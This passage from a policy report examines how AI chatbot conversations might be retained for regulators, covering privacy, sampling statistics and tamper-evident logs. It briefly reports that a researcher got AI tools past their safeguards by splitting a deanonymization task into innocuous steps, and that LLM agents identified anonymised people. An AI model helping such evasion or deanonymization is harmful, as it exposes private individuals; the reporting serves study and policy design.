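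The company that stores the conversations may also use them for its own purposes. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation for ads. People could opt out only by not using the assistant, and the change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

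Companies also keep conversations to train models. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. A commercial decision can therefore lead a company to keep chats for as long as MiFID II requires firms to keep recorded calls.

Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the original may not be enough. Models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, as Jones points out. The attorneys general also asked the court to keep models trained on sensitive chats out of the Character.AI sale, and cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. One was a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's information.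 A retention law could avoid this problem by forbidding training on records that a company keeps only because the law requires it.

### Why removing names is not enough

Companies often promise to remove names before they share conversations. Removing names works fairly well for a spreadsheet, where they are in one column, but ordinary details in a conversation can together identify someone even if none would alone.

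Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, has twins and is married to a man who works at the airport. In a town of 100,000 adults, perhaps one in 100 is a nurse, which leaves 1,000 people. If one in 50 of those has twins, 20 remain. If one in 40 of those has a spouse who works at the airport, the expected number is 0.5. The arithmetic is rough because the three traits aren't independent, but anyone who knows the town could probably name her from the conversation.

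Deleting these details would protect her but make the record less useful. If she was asking about a mortgage, the advice was based partly on her job and her children, and an investigator who couldn't see those details couldn't judge whether the advice was suitable. The heavily redacted first version of OpenAI's 20 million conversations had a similar problem, and the judge called it unusable.

Language models have made it much easier to put such clues together. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tried to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. A chatbot had interviewed 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, about how they used AI at work. Li gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to ordinary AI tools that can search the web, and the tools matched six to particular published works.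 Some matches revealed who had been interviewed, but others didn't, because a paper can have many authors. Li got round the tools' safeguards by dividing the job into small steps that looked harmless.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried this on more people in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose real identities they could check, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent correctly identified about two-thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

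Both experiments probably overstate the danger to an ordinary chatbot user. Scientists publish papers, and the Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real identities, so the AI had plenty to find online. A retired bus driver may have far less online. But chatbot users often reveal more than people do on a discussion site, and over a longer time. The person looking may also be an ex-husband or an employer who already knows most of the details and doesn't need to search the web.

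De-identified conversation records therefore need the same protection as named ones. A regulator can reasonably work with de-identified text in a secure room, but neither the regulator nor the deployer should publish the text or sell it as anonymous.

### Whether people hold back

Opponents of a mandate warn that people will ask less if they know a company keeps their questions, but there is little evidence about chatbots specifically. No published experiment seems to have told one group of users that a regulator might read their conversations, told another that nobody would, and compared what they asked.

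The closest test is an older study, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it remotely. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more openly. Outside observers also rated them as more willing to disclose. The researchers recorded both groups, so the difference came from believing a person was on the other end, not from the recording. People may therefore care more about who can read a record than about whether one exists.

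*Chilling Effects* (2016), by Jonathon Penney, compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Visits fell suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure. Some people apparently gave up lawful reading because they thought somebody might be watching. But Penney had no comparable group of readers who hadn't heard the news, so the drop may have had other causes. A spy agency is also more frightening than a consumer regulator checking on a mortgage lender, so records kept for a regulator may deter people less.

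A woman who asks a general assistant about a lump in her breast has much more to lose from a stored conversation than someone who asks a mortgage chatbot about interest rates, so a notice about record-keeping is more likely to deter her from asking. A company could avoid this by hiding the notice, but that would be worse, because she would then speak freely under the same false impression as Character.AI's users.

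### What the safeguards protect against

Supporters of retention usually propose limiting these risks with rules about storage and access. The table compares five such rules, including how well each would work if the deployer went bankrupt or lawmakers changed their minds.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | If the deployer becomes insolvent | If the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Casual reading by staff; leaks through the live product | A buyer can take the store with everything else | No protection |
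| Encryption with keys held elsewhere | Theft; reuse by the deployer | Strong, if the key holder is independent and solvent | A new law could compel the key holder |
| Ban on other uses | Advertising and training | Works only if it binds the buyer | Lawmakers can repeal it |
| Access only by court order | Informal requests and routine browsing by officials | Doesn't prevent a sale unless the law says so | Lawmakers can lower the standard |
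| Audit of access | Snooping by staff | Stops when nobody pays for it | No protection |

Separate storage means keeping the regulator's records in a different system from the live product, with different passwords and access for fewer people. Staff who improve the chatbot or sell advertising then have no reason to see them. But each extra store is another that somebody can forget to secure, and the database that DeepSeek left open was itself a log store.

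Encryption can go further and stop the deployer from reading its own archive. A custodian, perhaps a regulator or a specialist company, creates two keys. It gives the deployer the public key, which can only encrypt records, and keeps the private key, which decrypts them. The mortgage lender's software encrypts each conversation as it saves it. Anyone who steals the archive or buys it in a bankruptcy sale gets unreadable text. If the lender wants to use the records for advertising, it has to ask the custodian.

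The lender will usually have a readable copy too, which weakens this protection. The chatbot needs earlier messages to continue a conversation, and staff need them to answer complaints. On Character.AI, the history is a large part of what users come for. Encrypting the archive doesn't protect that working copy, so a company has to delete it on a separate schedule. The custodian can also lose the key, which would make every archived record unreadable, and a court can order the custodian to unlock the records. Splitting the key among three organisations, any two of which can unlock a record together, protects against one organisation losing its share or one dishonest employee.

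A legal ban on other uses would stop a company from treating compulsory records as free training data. Such a ban costs little and a court can enforce it, but it has to mention the police explicitly. Singapore's government told the public that data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing scheme, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could obtain the data under their ordinary powers, and they had already used it in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law allowing police use for seven kinds of serious crime. Germany's more carefully written law on motorway tolls for lorries forbids using or seizing the toll data under any other law, though politicians have repeatedly proposed opening the data to the police.

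Requiring a court order means someone independent can object on users' behalf, but judges can approve very large requests, as happened with OpenAI's users. The requirement can also defeat the purpose of the records, because a regulator that has to show suspicion about each customer cannot compare the advice given to men and women. The law could instead let a judge approve a random sample from one product for one stated question, and ban the regulator from passing anything to other agencies.

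Auditing access means recording each time anyone opens a conversation and having someone check whether they had a good reason. It tends to catch people after the damage is done. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' details. Coinbase had detected improper access in earlier months and dismissed the people involved, but they had already taken data on about 69,000 customers. A daily limit on how many records one person could open would have reduced the loss more than another audit.

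Insolvency needs its own rule, because an insolvent company's managers must try to raise money for its creditors. American broker-dealers must keep their records for the full required period even if they go out of business. An AI law could require the same, and add that compulsory records aren't an asset the company can sell and that they pass to the custodian, with storage paid for in advance. In the United States, Congress would probably have to make that rule, since bankruptcy law is federal.

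No safeguard can bind a future legislature. A government that wants to find women who have had abortions, or people who have criticised it, can repeal a ban on other uses and order the custodian to unlock the archive. But it can't recover conversations once the custodian has destroyed the key and the deployer has deleted its working copy.

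## How long to keep records, and whether a sample is enough

Deleting a conversation protects the people in it but also destroys evidence of any harm. A retention rule must therefore set a deletion date, and the best date depends on how long people take to notice harm and how long they legally have to make a claim. The rule must also specify whether a deployer keeps every conversation until then or only a sample.

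### How long harm takes to come to light

Nobody seems to have measured how long harmful AI outputs take to come to light, so any calculation has to start from an assumption. Suppose half are discovered within 12 months, half of the rest within the next 12, and so on. This is an exponential distribution, in which an undiscovered harm is equally likely to surface in any given month. The share discovered within t months is then 1 − 2^(−t/12). A deployer that keeps all records for two months will still have the relevant one when the harm is discovered in about 11% of cases. Keeping them for six months would cover 29% of cases, and 36 months would cover 88%.

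The first year of storage covers 50% of cases, the second another 25% and the third 12.5%, while each year adds the same number of private conversations to the archive. A 36-month archive holds 18 times as many conversations as a two-month one but covers only eight times as many cases.

Real figures exist for other kinds of wrongdoing. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, described by fraud examiners around the world, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive reports how old phone and internet records were when the authorities in nine countries asked for them.

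| Months | Assumed curve | Workplace frauds detected by then | Phone and internet data no older than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | Not given | 67% |
| 6 | 29% | 33% | 86% |
| 12 | 50% | 56% | 98% |
| 24 | 75% | 78% | Not given |
| 36 | 88% | 87% | Not given |
| 60 | 97% | 95% | Not given |

The fraud figures are close to the assumed curve, but they include only detected frauds, so the true lag is probably longer. They also measure the lag from the start of each fraud, and many frauds continued until someone noticed, so an employer that kept only two months of invoices might still have the latest false one. Similarly, if a chatbot still has a fault when a regulator discovers it, a short archive will show the fault in recent conversations, but not what the chatbot told its first victims.

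The lag also depends on how the fraud is detected. ACFE found a median of six months when the employer detected the fraud through surveillance or monitoring, and 24 months when the police notified the employer. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A chatbot's customer has no colleagues who might notice that the advice she received was odd, so a regulator that relies on complaints needs a longer retention period than one that inspects records regularly.

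The phone and internet figures make short retention look better than it is. The police often know about a crime soon after it happens, and they couldn't ask for data that companies had already deleted. In most of the EU, companies deleted it after a year or less. According to the European Commission, most countries said that older data could be crucial even though the police used it less often. Complex financial crimes, for example, often took several months to detect.

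For some products, a smooth curve does not describe when customers notice bad advice. A borrower who follows bad advice to fix her mortgage rate for two years will probably notice when the deal ends, so a 12-month archive would be almost useless to her and a 30-month archive would usually be enough. A rule could require the lender to keep the conversation until six months after the fixed rate ends. The lender might then have to keep some records for more than ten years, but only for customers with ten-year deals.

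### How long people have to sue

A limitation period is the time the law allows for bringing a claim. In England it is usually six years for breach of contract or negligence. Someone who discovers a financial loss from negligence after that may have three years from the discovery to sue, but no more than 15 years from the negligent act. For a child's personal injury claim, the usual three years start at 18, so a company whose chatbot harms a ten-year-old could be sued up to 11 years later.

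Retention periods are sometimes shorter than the time people have to sue. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a borrower can sue for discrimination up to five years after it happened, but lenders must keep records of most applications for only 25 months. A borrower with a valid claim could sue in the fourth year, after the lender had lawfully deleted the records.

The general retention period has to cover only the time a customer takes to notice a problem and complain. Once she complains, a duty to preserve her conversation can protect it until the dispute ends. Most people complain long before they sue, so keeping everything for the longest possible limitation period would mean storing millions of conversations for 15 years to help with a few unusual claims.

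### Keeping less for longer

A rule can also set different periods for different parts of the record. The mortgage lender might keep the full text for a few months, a short summary for years, and any disputed conversation until the dispute ends. The periods in the table are only examples.

| Tier | What the lender keeps | Period | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | The conversation, hidden instructions, stored memory and retrieved documents | 6 months | Whether the advice suited what the customer had said |
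| Reduced record | The date, recommended term, version numbers and a hash of the text | 6 years | How many people got each recommendation, and whether a customer's own copy is genuine |
| Flagged case | The full record of any conversation under complaint or investigation | Until the case ends | The same as from the full record |

Some AI companies already keep different records for different lengths of time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when consumers delete a chat, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days. If its automated safety systems have flagged the chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Full records can be kept for a short time even for sensitive business uses. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, most organisations that previously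 had no data retained have had to accept 30 days of storage since June 2026 if they use its most capable models.

Anthropic's safety scores also show the weakness of a reduced record. In the third year, the company may still have a score for a conversation whose text it has deleted, so nobody can check whether the score was right. Similarly, the lender's reduced record shows that the chatbot recommended a two-year deal, but not whether the chatbot mentioned the charge for leaving early, because nobody thought to record that.

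The third tier needs a limit too, because a company could otherwise keep a conversation indefinitely by leaving the case open. A rule could require someone to review each flagged case every year and delete the record unless there is still a reason to keep it.

### What a random sample can detect

Even six months of full records contains a lot of private conversation, and a very large deployer could avoid storing most of it by keeping a random sample. If p is the share of outputs that are harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

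A sample can help a regulator measure how often a chatbot goes wrong, but it will rarely help a particular victim. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, about 300,000 records give a 95% chance of catching at least one. (For any rare harm with probability p, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by p.) A service that produces 100 million outputs a day could collect 300,000 records by keeping 0.3% of that day's outputs. It would also produce about 1,000 harmful outputs that day, and the sample would include about three of them. People who received the others would have no record to support a complaint.

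Measuring the rate of harmful outputs takes more records than finding one example. If a sample contains three harmful outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the sample's rate to nearly three times it. To know the rate to within about 20%, the regulator would need around 100 harmful outputs, which means collecting ten million records. If the service recorded 0.3% of its outputs each day, this would take just over a month.

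A sample with no harmful outputs doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), tests of 2,000 outputs per model typically found no failures. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 670, which would mean 150,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily outputs. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), people use these models so much that problems nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

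Laboratory tests can estimate some rare failures without using customers' conversations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computing, so the researchers altered each model to answer harmfully more often and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model doesn't have, and it covers only the requests that researchers think to try.

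Someone also has to examine the stored sample. Reading 300,000 records at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, so software would have to screen them first. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, human reviewers would get about 300 false alarms along with the three harmful outputs. They could read those in a day, but they would not see any harmful output the software missed.

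The number of records needed depends on how rare the harm is and hardly at all on how busy the service is. A rule that let every deployer keep records of 0.3% of its conversations would leave small deployers with too few. With 500 conversations a day, the mortgage lender would keep one or two daily and could go months without catching a fault that affects one customer in 100. The rule should instead set a minimum number of records, and a deployer with fewer conversations than that should keep them all.

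### Comparing two groups

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to 2% of men and 3% of women. In a small sample, the women might do better by luck, so the regulator has to decide how many people to compare. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve. The number of people needed in each group is

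(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

which comes to about 3,800. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the gap squared. Because of the square, small gaps are expensive to find. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 people in each group. If the harm is much rarer, say two cases in 100,000 against three, it takes nearly four million.

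A mortgage lender could find the larger gap within a few weeks of full records, but the gap is harder to find when it affects a minority group. If 5% of customers belong to the group, a simple random sample has to include about 76,000 customers to reach 3,800 members of the group. A regulator that checks many groups will also get false alarms. With 20 unrelated comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

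The regulator also has to know which group each user belongs to, and the deployer may never have asked. OpenAI doesn't collect its users' gender, so for *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) it estimated gender from first names. It left out people whose names aren't typically masculine or feminine, and countries where it couldn't classify at least half of the users.

Guessing which group people belong to makes a gap between groups look smaller. If 10% of the men and women in the earlier example end up in the wrong group, the rates appear to be 2.1% and 2.9%, and the regulator needs about 6,000 people in each group instead of 3,800. The errors may also fall mostly on people whose names are unfamiliar to whoever built the list, who may be the people the regulator is most worried about.

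American lenders generally have to ask mortgage applicants about their ethnicity, race and sex, so a lender could get this information for some chatbot users by matching their conversations to later applications. That would leave out everyone who never applied, including anyone the chatbot put off. A regulator could instead ask a random sample of customers to answer a short questionnaire, and an independent body could keep the answers from the lender. Some people would refuse, but this seems better than making all customers state their ethnicity before they can ask about interest rates.

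### Why sample people or conversations instead of messages

The 3,800 messages have to go to 3,800 different people. If a regulator instead takes 20 messages to each of 190 people, many will repeat the same information, because a chatbot's error about a customer in one message will probably recur in others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of messages per person and r is how strongly messages to the same person resemble each other. If r is 0.3, the 3,800 messages provide about as much information as 570 independent ones.

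Sampling messages also gives more weight to people who write a lot, which can change the result. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in only 0.05% of messages. Both figures can be correct, but the first is more useful for estimating how many people are at risk.

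A single message may also look harmless without the rest of the conversation. If a deployer keeps each message with a probability of 0.3%, the chance that it keeps both messages in any given pair is nine in a million. Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule by explaining that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The harm alleged in the lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine also developed over months.

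For a mortgage chatbot that most people use once, it is probably right to sample individual conversations. For a companion chatbot, it is better to sample users and keep all their conversations for a time. OpenAI does this for its usage statistics, following 0.1% of the users who opened accounts in a certain period. The disadvantage is that the few sampled users lose much more privacy than everyone else. A deployer can spread that loss among more people by sampling new users every few months, but it will then miss harm that takes longer to develop.

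### Keeping more of the risky conversations

Random samples contain mostly harmless conversations. In stratified sampling, a deployer divides its records into groups and keeps a larger share of the riskier ones. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations involve someone in serious debt, and one in 1,000 of these contains a harmful output, compared with one in a million of the other conversations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output, a regulator would need about 270,000 records from a simple random sample, but only about 3,000 from the debt conversations.

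The sample would no longer be representative of all the service's conversations, but the regulator can correct for that by weighting the records. If the deployer keeps one debt conversation in ten and one other conversation in 1,000, each debt record counts as ten conversations and each other record as 1,000. This works only if the deployer records how likely it was to keep each conversation.

To catch a harmful output quickly, a regulator should sample almost entirely from the debt conversations. To measure the overall rate of such outputs, it should use Neyman allocation, which gives more of the sample to strata that are larger or more variable. Here, that would mean about a quarter of the sample for the debt conversations and the rest for the other conversations. Researchers have begun to use approximate versions of this rule to test language models, according to *Prioritizing Repeated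 LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026).

Risk-triggered sampling keeps a conversation only after a trigger such as a complaint, a mention of suicide or a warning from a safety filter. This concentrates storage where trouble is most likely, but the archive misses any harm that the trigger can't recognise. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's safety filters with a second assessment by one of the company's models. The filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

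Gaps like these could lead a regulator to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a chatbot harms English and Spanish speakers equally often, but the filter catches 60% of the harmful English conversations and 30% of the Spanish ones. Harm will then appear twice as common among English speakers in the archive, and an investigator who has only the flagged conversations can't discover the mistake.

Complaints and news reports are biased too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a count of public incidents depends on how often a system does harm, how many people use it and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The incidents in public databases tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English. The team searched one database for reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm in American users or failing to discourage it,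 and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 reports represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases, because a few described many people at once.

A deployer can correct for the trigger's mistakes by also keeping a random sample of the conversations that didn't set it off. If a service has ten million unflagged conversations, and reviewers find five harmful ones in a random 100,000, the trigger probably missed about 500. The random sample doesn't have to be large, but without it nobody can tell how much the trigger misses.

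### Who draws the sample

A deployer that chooses its own sample can leave out embarrassing conversations. If it knows in advance which conversations the regulator will see, it can also treat those customers better. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A chatbot company could similarly send the sampled customers to a more expensive model or add an extra check to their answers.

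The simplest protection is to choose the sample after the chatbot has answered. The deployer keeps everything for, say, 30 days and numbers each conversation. The regulator then publishes a random number that nobody could have known in advance. A standard formula combines that number with each conversation's number to give a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer keeps the conversations that score below 0.003. Anyone with the list of conversation numbers can repeat the calculation. To sample people instead of conversations, the deployer numbers accounts.

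This method requires the deployer to store every conversation for a month, so it gives up some of the privacy that sampling is supposed to provide. That loss seems justified, because a sample that the deployer can prepare for is weak evidence. A deployer that refuses to store everything even briefly could decide at random whether to keep each conversation as it ends, using a secret key that an outside body holds, but the regulator would have to trust that the software carries out each decision.

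The lender could still leave conversations off the list. If it rents its model, the provider bills it for each request, so the regulator can compare the number of requests with the number of records without reading any conversations. The regulator can also talk to the chatbot itself and check that those conversations are on the list. If the lender drops 1% of its records at random, 300 test conversations give the regulator a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, by the same formula as before. A dishonest lender would drop only the bad answers, so the regulator's test conversations should cover subjects where it expects bad answers.

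### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

AI companies can also use a model to read their conversations and report only the general patterns. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with, leaving out private details.
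2. Software puts conversations with similar answers into groups, called clusters.
3. A model writes a title and short description for each cluster.
4. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.

Analysts then see a cluster's description and size but not the conversations in it. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, the system put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 real ones cost about $49, which a regulator could easily afford.

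In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the system (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The Stanford team found that people had handed over work with real consequences in more than half of the conversations it studied. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A regulator could use findings like these to decide which kinds of advice to inspect more closely.

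The outside groups still depended on Anthropic. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff ran the analyses and reviewed every cluster before passing it on. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, partly to avoid revealing how users had got round Anthropic's safeguards. The studies excluded business customers' conversations, so they would have missed a lender's chatbot running on Claude. The researchers could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed Anthropic, but a regulator investigating the company would need to control the sample and the questions itself.

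The descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns that the clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms", and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. For counting, it recommends fixed categories. The mortgage lender could ask the model whether the chatbot recommended two, five or ten years. But someone would still have to read some of the conversations to check the model's answers, and the system's privacy rules don't allow that.

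Clio misses rare harm by design, because it discards small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour never occurs. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results back to individual accounts, so it can look for problems that outside researchers can't see. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the public version never analyses a particular person's behaviour, so it doesn't help an individual complainant either.

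The privacy protection also has limits. Testers from Imperial College London failed to identify anyone from the results of the 2026 studies, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of the system, that such layered safeguards can leak private details.

Summaries also share a weakness with published counts: once the lender has deleted the conversations, a regulator can't ask a new question about them.

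## How to show that records have not been altered

A regulator can rely on stored conversations only if the deployer can't change them undetected. Suppose the mortgage lender's chatbot told a customer in March to fix her rate for two years. She complains in November, and a manager changes "two" to "ten" before the regulator sees the conversation. American securities rules address this by controlling how firms store records. Cryptography lets outsiders detect such a change even if they don't trust the lender's storage.

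### Write-once storage and audit trails

When the SEC first set conditions for brokers' electronic records in 1997, optical disks were the usual way to store them. Rule 17a-4 therefore required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC later accepted ordinary storage with software that blocks changes until the retention period ends.

In 2022 the SEC added an audit-trail alternative, which lets a firm change or delete a record if its system can recreate the original. According to the text on eCFR, the system must log every change and deletion, when it happened and, if a person made it, who that person was. The manager could still change "two" to "ten", but the system would have to keep the old text and identify him.

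The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains the reasons. Firms did their daily work on constantly updated systems and copied records to a separate WORM archive only to comply with the rule. The archives were harder to search, so SEC staff usually requested records from the everyday systems and asked for the WORM copy only if they suspected someone had altered a record. Even a rarely used archive has value, because a manager who knows that an untouched copy exists has less reason to tamper. The audit trail is supposed to provide the same check within the system a firm already uses.

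Trade groups had asked for the looser rule that the derivatives regulator adopted in 2017, which required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result that examiners could test. An AI regulator could use the same test by having the lender edit a dummy record and then produce the original.

The SEC's audit-trail requirement applies to final records, not drafts. The SEC clarified this, using a draft trading ledger as its example, after firms asked when the trail had to begin. An AI rule would need to specify which text is final. If the final text is what the customer sees on the screen, a lender could discard what the model wrote before a filter changed it.

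With either option, the firm still runs the storage, so an administrator with enough access might be able to change a record and its audit trail together. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a logging system for AI agents, makes a similar point about CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon, so they don't help in a dispute with Amazon.

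### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing.

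If the lender sent the regulator the hash of every conversation on the day it took place, the regulator could later check any of them for changes. A hash chain achieves this with a single hash. The software hashes each conversation, then hashes the result together with the previous link to make the next link:

new link = H(previous link, H(conversation))

H is the hash function. The table shows a chain of three records before and after the manager edits the second. It uses invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

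| Record | Advice | Original link | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix for five years | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| 2 | Fix for two years, changed to ten | B940 | 2FD8 |
| 3 | Fix for three years | 51AA | E603 |

The edited record no longer produces the link B940. If the manager replaces that link with 2FD8, the third link no longer follows from the second, so he has to replace it and every later link. A computer can do this quickly, and the new chain will be consistent. Only someone who kept the original last link, 51AA, can tell that the chain has changed. A hash chain therefore protects against tampering by the lender only if somebody outside the lender holds a recent link.

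Some logging systems also use secret keys that change over time, and erase each old key after use. An intruder who breaks in today can't forge yesterday's entries, because the system has erased the key for them. This property, called forward integrity, doesn't stop a dishonest lender, which could have copied the keys before erasing them.

The lender still needs a protected backup of the conversations, because the chain only detects changes.

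### Merkle trees

A chain is inefficient when a regulator wants to check one conversation among many. To connect the 500,000th of a million records to the last link, the lender would have to supply the hashes of the 500,000 records after it, about 16 megabytes of data. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 640 bytes.

Take four conversations with hashes a, b, c and d. The software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results together:

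1. AB = H(a, b)
2. CD = H(c, d)
3. root = H(AB, CD)

The regulator already has the root. To prove that the third conversation is in the tree, the lender supplies its text and the hashes d and AB. The regulator hashes the text to get c, combines c with d to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root, the regulator knows that the conversation is in the tree and unchanged, without having read the other three.

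Each extra level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. A million records need 20 levels (2²⁰ is just over a million), so a proof contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. A billion records need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Proofs can be larger in a real log. *Right to History* (2026), which applies these methods to AI agents, cites a 2009 design by Crosby and Wallach that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Crosby and Wallach calculated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes for the same log.

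A regulator can also check that the lender has only added to the log. If the lender adds four conversations to a log of four, the old tree becomes the left half of a new one. The lender supplies the root of the right half, and the regulator hashes it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged. Trees of uneven size take a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

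### Timestamps and outside witnesses

A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The lender sends a hash of the record, not its text, to a timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. Only the service can produce this signature, but anyone can check it. If a manager rewrites the record of a March conversation in November, the new version can get only a November timestamp. EU law presumes that a timestamp from a qualified provider is accurate.

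Timestamps alone don't stop the lender from preparing two versions in March and choosing between them later. Publishing the log's root prevents this by committing the lender to a single log. If the lender sends the root to the regulator, a consumer group and a newspaper every hour, it would have to persuade all three to change their copies before it could alter the log unnoticed. The three also need to compare their copies, or the lender could send a different root to each. A year of hourly roots takes up only about 280 kilobytes.

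Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described digital timestamping in 1991, and their company, Surety, later published a hash each week in the classified section of *The New York Times*. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes using a public blockchain for the same purpose, because no single company can rewrite one.

The lender can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last published a root. Publishing every hour is probably often enough, because few customers complain that quickly. A lender that published monthly would have weeks to revise its records.

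### Certificate Transparency

Websites already depend on public logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate from one of many companies that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011 hackers broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google, and somebody then used it to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, in which public logs list certificates in Merkle trees.

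The company issuing a certificate submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to include it. Since 2018 Chrome and Safari have rejected new public certificates that lack these promises. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in their name. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued it during a test.

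The logs now cover billions of certificates, so the technology works on a large scale. But a log of chatbot answers would be harder to enforce. Certificate companies submit their certificates because browsers reject those that aren't logged. The lender's own software displays its chatbot's answers, so no independent software would reject an unlogged one. Certificates are also public, so Google could search the logs for its own name. A log of conversations would have to contain only hashes to be safe, so a customer could recognise hers only if she had her own copy of the conversation.

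### False and missing records

A hash shows only that a text hasn't changed since the software hashed it. If the lender's software stores "ten" when the customer's screen showed "two", the false record will pass every check. Checking the log also won't reveal a conversation that never reached it. Rule 17a-4 requires systems to check automatically that they store records completely and accurately, but this check covers only records that enter the system, so it wouldn't have caught the bankers' WhatsApp messages.

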